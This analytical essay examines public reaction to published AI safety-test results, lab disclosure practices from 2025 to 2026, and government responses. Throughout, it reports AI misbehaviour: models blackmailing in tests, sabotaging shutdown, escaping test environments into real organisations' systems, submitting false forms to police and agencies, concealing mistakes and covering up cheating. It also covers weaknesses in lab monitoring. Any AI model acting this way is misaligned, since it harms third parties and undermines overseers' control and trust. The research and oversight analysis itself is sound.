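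YouGov's figures are the best evidence that concern about AI did change. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a rise of 19 points among liberals over three years and none among conservatives. In a poll of September 18 to 21, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. If frightening stories affected everyone alike, conservatives should have become more worried too. They may have seen different stories, or they may have followed President Trump, who called talk of risks to humanity a hoax. Liberals may have become more worried in reaction against him. Much else happened in those three years besides safety tests, including an election and a national argument about data centres.

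Before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of news coverage from the effects of everything else that happened in the same months. That includes the event itself, since people might have heard about a break-in from a colleague or an official warning. Unchanged results are ambiguous too, because alarming stories and good personal experience with a chatbot could cancel out. Pollsters could do better by returning to the same people within days of a disclosure and asking what they had heard about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) comes from a standing panel that answered some of the same AI questions in the spring and again in June and July, so the kind of panel this study would need already exists.

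### What one survey can and can't show

Yao and Xi (2026) applied the social amplification framework to individuals, in a survey of 811 users of generative AI in mainland China. They used a mediation model, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. In a study of news coverage, for instance, *X* might be the amount of alarming coverage a person has seen, *M* how risky they think AI is, and *Y* how willing they are to use it. The researcher estimates two equations:

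*M* = *aX* + error

*Y* = *c*′*X* + *bM* + error

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of *c*′ + *ab*. The product *ab* is the part of the effect that passes through perceived risk, and *c*′ is the rest. For example, if *a* is 0.5, *b* is −0.4 and *c*′ is −0.1 (all invented figures), the total effect is −0.3, and two-thirds of it passes through perceived risk.

This fits the framework well, since the framework assumes that coverage produces the public response through interpretation. But the researcher chose the direction of each causal link. If everyone answers all the questions at once, a model in which worried people seek out alarming stories will reproduce the same three correlations exactly, and so will one in which people who dislike using AI later decide that it must be dangerous. A bad experience with a chatbot could also cause both the worry and the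 reading.

A sample of users also leaves out anyone whom the coverage frightened away from AI altogether. And seeing more risk may not simply make people less accepting of AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, which drew on interviews with 10,294 people across 31 Chinese provinces, raises the possibility that people who engage closely with AI both accept it and see its risks. In a single survey, this pattern would look as if alarm had made people keener on AI.

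Surveying the same people twice would help establish whether their concern came before or after they saw the coverage. Assigning the coverage at random is better, because people who are already worried then can't choose the more alarming stories.

### Experiments with different stories

The largest such study tested the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their predictions in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society (such as bias), or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about various harms.

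The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, so worrying about a new danger evidently doesn't make people worry less about others. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is strong evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about readers. It doesn't address the version that Sarah Shoker and other critics care about most, in which the companies' warnings take up room in newspapers and legislatures. Front-page space and committee time are limited, and Bryce's team found that COVID-19 pushed other health stories out of the American press. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, soon after people had read them. Years of repetition might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing.

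People may see more risk in AI without becoming less willing to use it. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, gave 491 people material that stressed either the benefits or the risks of using generative AI for health advice. They also varied whether the model was general or specialist, and whether earlier users reported that it had done better or worse than expected. Stressing the risks raised perceived risk, but on average it didn't change people's attitude to using the AI or their intention to use it. Participants never used a model or saw one of its answers, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with a real symptom and a real chatbot. Even so, the result suggests that more worry need not mean fewer customers, so the publicity cost *k* in the earlier worked example could be small even if a story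 frightens everyone who reads it.

How much a risk lowers people's acceptance of AI seems to depend on the kind of harm. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three survey experiments with Chinese internet users, using scenarios of personal property loss, loss to social welfare, and conflict between technology and ethics. All three scenarios lowered acceptance of generative AI, property loss the most and ethical conflict the least. If the same holds for safety tests, a dull finding about prompt injection, which could let an attacker empty someone's account, would, if explained to people, lower their acceptance more than a story about blackmail.

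Another set of experiments bears on whether one lab's failure damages its rivals. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, who read about a mistake by either an AI system or a human official. In one case, participants read about a mistake involving disability benefits in one American state, then judged how likely a similar mistake was in another. They generalised more from the AI's mistake than from the person's. The researchers favour the explanation that people think AI systems are much alike but expect officials to differ from one another.

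This supports the prediction that damage will spread across the industry, and it gives labs a reason to care about each other's mistakes. It also suggests that a careful lab gets less credit for it than it might expect. However, the systems in these studies were government tools that had made errors in use. Readers may distinguish more sharply between Claude and ChatGPT, which they know by name, than between two anonymous benefit calculators.

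None of these experiments used the result of a safety test, but researchers could easily build one from the blackmail story. They could give one group of readers only the 84% figure, a second group the same figure with an explanation that the company was fictional and the model lacked alternatives, and a third group an account of a real break-in. They could then ask all three groups separate questions about AI, Anthropic, its competitors and the government. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much omitting the test conditions changes readers' answers.

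### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* that trust builds slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it. He called this the asymmetry principle and gave several reasons for it. Bad news usually takes the form of a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good management consists mostly of nothing happening. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Once they distrust somebody, they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

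To test the idea, Slovic gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a large nuclear plant in their own community. Some items were meant to raise trust in the plant's managers and others to lower it. The students rated how strongly each would affect their trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The bad news had far more effect. The only good news that made a substantial difference was an advisory board of local people and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

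Safety testing fits this account well, because a test that finds nothing is not an event and hardly anyone reports it. The exception is also relevant to labs, because the students responded to a transfer of power to outsiders rather than to a reassuring fact about the plant.

The test relied on students predicting their own reactions, which people may be poor at. It also didn't ensure that the good and bad items were equally important, and there is no obvious unit for comparing a year without accidents with a lie to the government. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, found that the size of the imbalance depended on how specific the information was and how dangerous the hazard seemed. A lab's general promise to test carefully therefore does little to offset news of a particular break-in, but a specific piece of good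 news might offset more.

Prior opinion matters more than whether the news is good or bad. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, repeated Slovic's exercise with 396 people in Britain, using invented events about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the larger effect overall. But most people in Britain already disliked such food, and when the researchers divided participants by their existing views, those with firm opinions on either side mostly interpreted the events to fit their views. Bad news still had the larger effect among people in the middle.

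On this evidence, a bad safety test result will reduce trust in the labs most among people who haven't made up their minds about them. The 45% of Americans with no trust at all in AI's leaders can't trust them any less, and they will probably dismiss a reassuring system card as public relations. The few enthusiasts will find a reason to excuse a bad result.

Trust can also recover after it is broken. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had people play a repeated game in which they handed money to a partner, who could return it or keep it. After the partner had let them down, a run of fair behaviour restored most of the trust. When the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same run of fair behaviour. The players were strangers in a laboratory, so the result applies only loosely to companies with millions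 of customers. It does suggest that hiding a failure damages trust in an AI lab more than the failure itself.

### Admitting a fault or having it exposed

Researchers in law and public relations call revealing damaging information before an opponent can "stealing thunder." In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found that mock jurors were kinder to a side whose own lawyer brought up the damaging fact than to one whose opponent did.

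Companies seem to benefit in the same way. In three experiments reported in *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2014), people found a company more trustworthy, and were more willing to choose its products, when it disclosed a problem itself than when a third party did. The advantage was greater for companies that started with a poor reputation, which is encouraging for the AI industry, whose leaders three-quarters of Americans distrust. One reason may be that people are less interested in a story the company has already told them. *Is Old News No News?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) tracked people's eye movements and found that they paid less attention to bad publicity about a company when the company had already told them of the problem.

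Journalists may react differently from customers. Arpan and Pompper (2003) found in *Stormy Weather* that an organisation that volunteered its bad news gained credibility with journalists but also made them more interested in the story. A lab that discloses an incident could therefore face more articles but suffer less harm from each.

Almost all of this research compares admission with exposure, but a lab deciding what to publish also considers the possibility that nobody will ever find out. Schilke and Reimann (2025) included that possibility in *The Transparency Dilemma*, a study of people who had used AI in their work. People who admitted it were trusted less than those who kept quiet, and those exposed by someone else were trusted least. The same order is likely to hold for safety failures, though using AI is very different from losing control of it. If admission lowers trust in a lab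 by *S*, exposure lowers it by *E*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, the lab can expect to keep more trust by admitting the fault only when *S* is less than *qE*. For example, if admission lowers trust by 10 points and exposure by 25, the lab does better by admitting the fault if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 40%. The chance may well be that high for a break-in at another company, which has its own records of the intrusion, but it may be lower for a worrying internal test result known to six employees.

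The benefit also depends on what people think the admission is for. *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found in further mock trials that the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had made the admission as a tactic. Critics such as Serazio already tell the public that the labs' warnings help to sell their products. If many readers accept this, a lab could suffer the full damage from publishing a bad result and get little credit for candour.

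Readers may not count a system card as an admission, because a fault that a company disclosed can look, in a newspaper, much like one that a reporter uncovered. Anthropic described the blackmail test in its system card on the day it released Claude Opus 4, but few people read a 120-page card, and most of those who heard about the test learned of it from a headline.

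## What labs published before and after the headlines

Within days of the blackmail headlines in May 2025, people were arguing that if a lab published a bad result and got little credit for candour, it might publish less next time, and its competitors might keep their own results quiet. Enough has happened since to check this argument against what the labs published.

### Was Anthropic punished for openness?

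Before Claude Opus 4 came out, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which its openness would push other labs to be safer. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, published in Fortune on May 27, 2025, five days after the launch, Goldman (2025) praised Anthropic for publishing its results but thought the headlines and the backlash would probably make other companies less forthcoming about their own models.

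Some people in online forums put it more strongly, complaining that newspapers had vilified Claude and punished the only organisation that openly published such research. OpenAI had also published such research, including the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA in its system card two years earlier.

Others replied that some of the criticism had nothing to do with openness. They thought Anthropic had presented Claude's willingness to report users to the authorities as a desirable feature. One of them imagined a carmaker advertising a car that won't start when the parking meter has run out, so that the driver gets a ticket. People who criticized that car would be objecting to the product, not punishing the maker for its honesty. Defenders of Anthropic pointed out that the system card listed this behaviour among "more concerning extremes", so the company evidently didn't want it. But a reader who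 saw only Sam Bowman's post on X could easily have taken the behaviour for a feature.

An estimate of the business a lab loses to hostile coverage should count only the customers who leave because of an exaggerated or garbled story. A business that drops Claude over the emails to regulators has understood the result correctly, and Anthropic would have lost that customer however calmly the press reported it.

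### The cards that were already missing

Goldman gave two examples of companies holding back information. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model and didn't need one. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Both cases came before the blackmail story broke on May 22, so the story can't have caused them.

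Earlier scares, including the one over GPT-4, might have contributed to the cutbacks in safety reports, but haste to release new models seems a likelier cause. Labs were already cutting back before Anthropic suffered for publishing a long report, so if they had published less after May as well, it could have been the same trend continuing.

A lab that leaves a result out of its card may still see someone else publish it, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale. In the same month, the research group Palisade said that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in its tests, even when told to allow the shutdown.

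*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from before the headlines. It came out in August 2025, but its evidence stops at the end of 2024. The researchers scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. They broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them about public reporting of a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

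OpenAI scored highly, yet a few months later it released GPT-4.1 without a card. A yes-or-no indicator can record that a company reports safety evaluations, but not that it skipped one model or published weeks late. The method also measures what companies say more than what they do. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have disclosed their defences for security reasons. Repeating the scoring with documents from 2026 would allow a direct comparison, ideally with added indicators for lateness and for the share of models that have a card.

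### What each lab published later

Anthropic kept publishing bad news about its own models after the headlines. Its *Agentic Misalignment* study appeared a month later. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial version of a new kind of report on the risk that its models might sabotage the work they are given. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of a resulting catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

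A later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, drew more alarming coverage in February 2026. NDTV said the model had assisted in chemical weapon development and sent emails without permission. Anthropic again kept publishing, and later released case studies of models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. It presented them as a follow-up to its blackmail research, which had brought it the worst headlines.

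One embarrassing disclosure concerned a lapse in Anthropic's own safeguards rather than a constructed scenario. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it added filters to stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had published the figures itself, in the fourth section of its risk report, where a specialist reporter found them.

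OpenAI also seems to have become more open, though the evidence comes from two models that are hard to compare. It published no card for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was not at the frontier. In 2026 it published a full card for GPT-6 Astra, including the results on evading monitoring, but Astra plainly was at the frontier. The company may have published more because the model was more advanced, because its policy had changed, or both. Comparing GPT-4.1 with a minor OpenAI model from 2026 would be fairer.

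Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI answered a detailed METR questionnaire and supplied non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR could publish without their approval. This arrangement gives the companies less control over the wording than they have over a system card. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement.

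### The disclosures of 2026

From July 2026, most of the news was about models that had affected real systems. Who disclosed these cases first gives some indication of how willing the labs were to disclose them, because a lab that announces something nobody else knew has shown much more openness than one that confirms a story after a reporter calls.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who moved first |
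|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, though the victim had apparently noticed |
| July 30 | Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic, after a rival's disclosure |
| August 4 | Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in a British government test | The government tester |
| August | A Meta model entered another company's systems | Unclear; Meta confirmed it |
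| September 9 | A fourth break-in by a Claude model | Anthropic, while preparing for an outside review |
| September | Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | Unclear; Google confirmed it |
| September 16 | Six incidents at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| September 24–26 | OpenAI agents misused outside websites, some of them governments' | OpenAI for some, outside researchers and the press for others |
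| September 26 | Labs were examining tens of thousands of episodes | The press |
| October 9 | Claude models submitted forms on government websites | Anthropic, though officials supplied the details |

OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its records. It went through 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. It had identified all three incidents by July 24, notified the victims on July 27, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data.

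Anthropic's announcement is the best example in the sequence of a lab volunteering bad news, because outsiders might never have discovered the break-ins. The two victims Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed them. Anthropic listed this as a difference from OpenAI's case, which implies that Hugging Face had noticed its own break-in and could have announced it instead of OpenAI.

However, Anthropic's first account, in July, was milder than the evidence later supported. The company blamed a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported this explanation the same day, along with Anthropic's statement that its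 usual safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that the models had also shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On September 9 it went further, saying it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In July the company had also been reassured by a newer research model that stopped when it realised its target was real, but that model didn't stop in most of the replays.

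Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had hurt the early analysis, which is believable for a report written within a week. The mistake still favoured the company, and a reader who followed only the July coverage would have seen only the milder account. Rules that reward speed will produce more first accounts like this one, so a lab's later corrections deserve as much coverage as its first announcement.

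The September report also added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's original search had missed it, and staff found it while assembling records for METR to review. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for a closer look by Claude, which found nothing else as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasized that a single testing partner was behind all four incidents. It was less critical of the models than Anthropic had been, treating the incidents more as a problem with suppliers than as four failures by models.

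In the British case, the tester published before the lab. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed eleven weeks later. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it did in all such tests at the time, so its report embarrassed the institute as well as the lab.

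Meta and Google also confirmed their own test incidents. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Companies usually confirm an incident because somebody else has asked about it, so these two cases are weaker evidence of willingness to disclose than Anthropic's July report.

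OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six more incidents on September 16. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, invented missing data and left notes for their future selves on how to cover up cheating. In two of the incidents, models uploaded material to public websites without asking the user. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, eleven months before the disclosure. OpenAI might have known about it and kept it private, or might not have noticed it. The time between discovery and publication is a better measure of a lab's openness than the time since the event, which depends heavily on how well the lab monitors its models.

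When OpenAI announced the incidents, it also promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases would take longer, and Fried and Sabin report that these would generally be those involving third parties. The deadlines are therefore loosest for break-ins, where a victim most needs to know, although OpenAI said it might issue an initial notice before finishing its investigation.

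Over the next ten days, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites. According to *AI*, a newsletter post about that month's incidents (Parekh, 2026), an independent analysis using data from the research firm Transluce found that OpenAI agents had also hit a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the analysis during the same ten days, before OpenAI had said anything about the site.

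### Tens of thousands of what?

On September 26 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, relied on unnamed sources, and the headline called the incidents "security incidents". In the article, "incident" meant any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Some incidents came from red-teaming, and most were not known to have harmed anyone.

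Seventeen days before the Axios report, Anthropic had reviewed 481 million transcripts and reported four incidents. Both counts can be right, because Anthropic counted only break-ins of a certain severity, while Axios's sources counted almost any kind of misbehaviour at more than one company. Even a low rate of misbehaviour also produces a large total across enough tests. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported attempts to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where the model couldn't finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts that could be counted as incidents, even if none succeeded.

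The article still revealed, as no lab had, that the companies had far more cases to work through than their public reports suggested. Mills also explained most of the qualifications in the text. But "tens of thousands of security incidents" suggests tens of thousands of break-ins, and anyone comparing the labs' openness before and after that day should first decide whether they are counting break-ins or cases to work through.

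### The visa applications

Anthropic published its next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on October 9. It sorted the cases into four categories, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Anthropic said that the impact had been minimal, that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and that it had briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked not to be named.

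*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official as saying that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

The phrase "a sensitive form" is accurate, but readers would not guess from it that a machine had sent the police false information about a killing. Anthropic contacted the government before publishing, so it was not hiding the events from those affected. The public got the vivid details only because the recipients were willing to talk. If the forms had gone to private companies that preferred to stay out of the news, the public might have read only the bland wording.

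The October cases also show that what a lab reports depends on where it sets its severity threshold. In September, Anthropic said it had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. The two reports are consistent because Anthropic rated the forms as much less severe, though a police department that had spent a day on a false lead might have considered them more serious.

### What stayed private

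Labs publish more than they did, but they still leave some material out. Anthropic removes text from the public versions of its risk reports if it would help people misuse a model, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". An internal team and some outside reviewers see the full version and comment on whether the cuts are appropriate.

One of those reviews shows that the cuts made the public version of Anthropic's risk report more reassuring than the full one. In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was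 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A lab would withhold this sort of material to protect either its reputation or its systems, since a list of what the monitors missed is useful to anyone hoping to get past them. Readers can't tell from the cuts alone which motive was stronger. A reviewer can help if they have seen the full text and are free to say how the published version differs from it, and Anthropic allowed METR to do that.

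Not every outside evaluator has that freedom. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock, Williams and colleagues examine a newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside a lab with much the same access as its staff. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, when one evaluator spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

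Under the terms of the visit, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms. The published report was still detailed, and the evaluators explained how significant the redactions were. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* omits some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't take those gaps into account.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a lab block publication of an evaluator's findings as long as the public learns when and why the assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to let evaluators in. But, as in the disclosure model, the lab would hold back the worst reports, and the public could mistake a bare statement that an assessment took place for a clean result.

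The team would rather give labs a narrow right to redact sensitive material and have the evaluators keep editorial control and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Dario Amodei has proposed similar limits for Anthropic, which could remove security details or trade secrets but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The hard cases will be findings that are both sensitive and unfavourable, such as a monitoring failure whose disclosure would embarrass the company and help an attacker.

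Labs that invite evaluators in case by case can also choose when to do so, and they may be more willing when they expect a good result. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the 2026 break-ins avoids part of this problem because the incidents were already public. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

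On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld far more, for a reason that is easier to accept. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or describe the methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had judged the discovery new and valid.

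The two companies published very few details of the result. This was hardly a chilling effect, because the obvious danger of publishing more was to everyone who relies on the cryptography, not to the companies. Neither company had to announce the result publicly, either. Outside mathematicians can't test a result they haven't seen, so a government agency's confirmation had to replace the usual check on such claims.

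Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want to make this split between public and private information routine. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they suggest that labs publish short summaries of how they use their own models and give the rest to regulators and trusted third parties. They admit that a lab may find some of its practices embarrassing to report, such as letting models work for long periods with little supervision. Publishing only summaries would limit the damage to the lab's reputation without keeping the facts from regulators. The public would then have to trust regulators to react, and the polls show that most people in the United States don't trust them to do so.

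### Why the labs disclosed more

Several things besides courage could explain why labs disclosed more in 2026. The influence of competitors' disclosures has the best direct evidence, because Anthropic said that OpenAI's announcement had prompted its search, which began two days later. Before July, nobody would have wondered why a lab hadn't reported a break-in during testing. After the announcement, customers and reporters had a reason to ask every lab about break-ins, so a lab that had searched and found something was safer publishing it. It could also gain from the comparison, as Anthropic tried to do in July by listing how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

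New legal duties account for some of the regular reports. California's law requires developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of models and to submit summaries every quarter, and the EU code of practice requires developers to describe how they use each model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note that neither specifies what a lab must make public about its internal models. The law therefore explains why a risk report exists better than it explains why a particular page is candid. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing its six incidents voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for doing so. Any company has an incentive to describe its disclosures as voluntary, and OpenAI may also have hoped to shape the standards before others wrote them.

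Fear of leaks explains some disclosures much better than others. The State Department had the visa applications and the Philadelphia police had the false tip, so Anthropic could hardly count on either staying secret. Axios had also just shown that people with knowledge of the investigations were talking to reporters. But the July victims hadn't noticed the intrusions, and several of OpenAI's six incidents took place entirely inside its own systems. In those cases, the most likely source of a leak was an employee. OpenAI's new procedure lets any employee flag a case for disclosure and appeal to senior leadership if overruled, which gives worried employees a way to raise concerns internally before going to a journalist.

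Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the threat of shareholder lawsuits gave them good reason to disclose bad news beforehand. The timing of Anthropic's corrections fits this explanation, because the company replaced its mild July account with a harsher one seven weeks before its filing became public. If it had cared only about looking good to investors, it could have left the July account in place. But a coming share sale can't be the only reason labs disclose, because Meta and Google's parent company, whose shares have traded for years, also confirmed incidents.

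The incidents also became more serious. A lab has more to report when its models can break into real companies than when they could only threaten a fictional engineer. A lab could publish ten times as many bad results in 2026 as in 2025 and still publish a smaller fraction of what it knew.

### How much four labs can prove

Anthropic kept publishing after May 2025 despite hostile coverage, so such coverage doesn't reliably stop a lab from publishing. The evidence can't rule out that Anthropic would have published even more if the headlines had been fairer.

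Researchers usually deal with that problem by using a comparison group. They would subtract the change in publications at labs that the headlines didn't mention from the change at Anthropic. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's score on a scale like that of Wang and colleagues rose from 70 to 80 while its competitors' average rose from 60 to 75. Anthropic's 10-point rise would be 5 points smaller than its competitors' average rise, which might suggest that the coverage had held it back.

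The subtraction works only if the headlines didn't affect the competitors, but Goldman argued that they would. If frightened competitors published less, Anthropic would look more open than it should. It would look as if the coverage had led Anthropic to publish less, when it hadn't, if Anthropic's example pushed competitors to publish more.

The number of leading labs is also too small to rule out chance. If the headlines targeted one lab out of four, that lab would show the biggest change one time in four by chance alone. Statisticians usually want that probability to be one in twenty or less before they take such a pattern seriously. More years of data won't fix this if the number of leading labs stays the same, and each year also brings new laws, stronger models and different news that could affect what labs publish.

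Comparing individual tests gives researchers far more cases than comparing companies, because a single card reports dozens of results. Only a few of those make the news. Researchers could list every test in one card, mark those that drew heavy coverage, and check which ones appear in the next card with the same number of attempts and the same level of detail. Labs also drop tests for good reasons, such as when every new model passes them, but that should happen to obscure tests as well as famous ones. Anthropic still reports the blackmail test so far, but some of what it has to report is good news, since it says its newer models do much better. A harder case would be a test that drew bad headlines and that the next model also failed.

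## What governments did after publicised results

The strongest action American officials took against an AI lab in 2026 came before anyone had reported a break-in by a model under test. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. An executive order from President Trump, also in June, called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) considers the Anthropic withdrawal alongside the order and argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

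Coverage of the test incidents can't explain any of this, since OpenAI and Anthropic didn't disclose those incidents until late July. Coverage of what the models could do might have contributed, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

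### Work that began before the headlines

Civil servants had also started work on AI incidents before the summer. By March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, was consulting on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) is the reply from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. On May 14 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides, quotes the government's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to the procedures agencies and companies already use when systems fail.

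Researchers outside government had been asking for such work since at least 2025. That July, Somani, Friedman and colleagues warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that nobody had set clear thresholds for an emergency response to an AI system that had escaped human control. In November, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* used nine case studies from safety-critical industries to suggest how the United States could design a reporting system.

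On July 15, 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The next day, Hugging Face disclosed that it had found an autonomous AI agent inside its systems, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI made its own announcement five days after that. If the White House had announced the group two days later, the group would have looked like a response to the break-in.

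### Eighteen days in the autumn

American officials moved much faster after September 26, when Axios reported that labs were examining tens of thousands of cases of misbehaviour. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that on September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry it out. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that its chairman, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, might let the industry set up a body to regulate itself.

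The table lists the main steps that followed, with the reasons officials gave.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Possible risks to consumers | The inquiry opened in the summer |
| October 9 | The task force says labs must report incidents | National security | Researchers had proposed federal reporting in 2025 |
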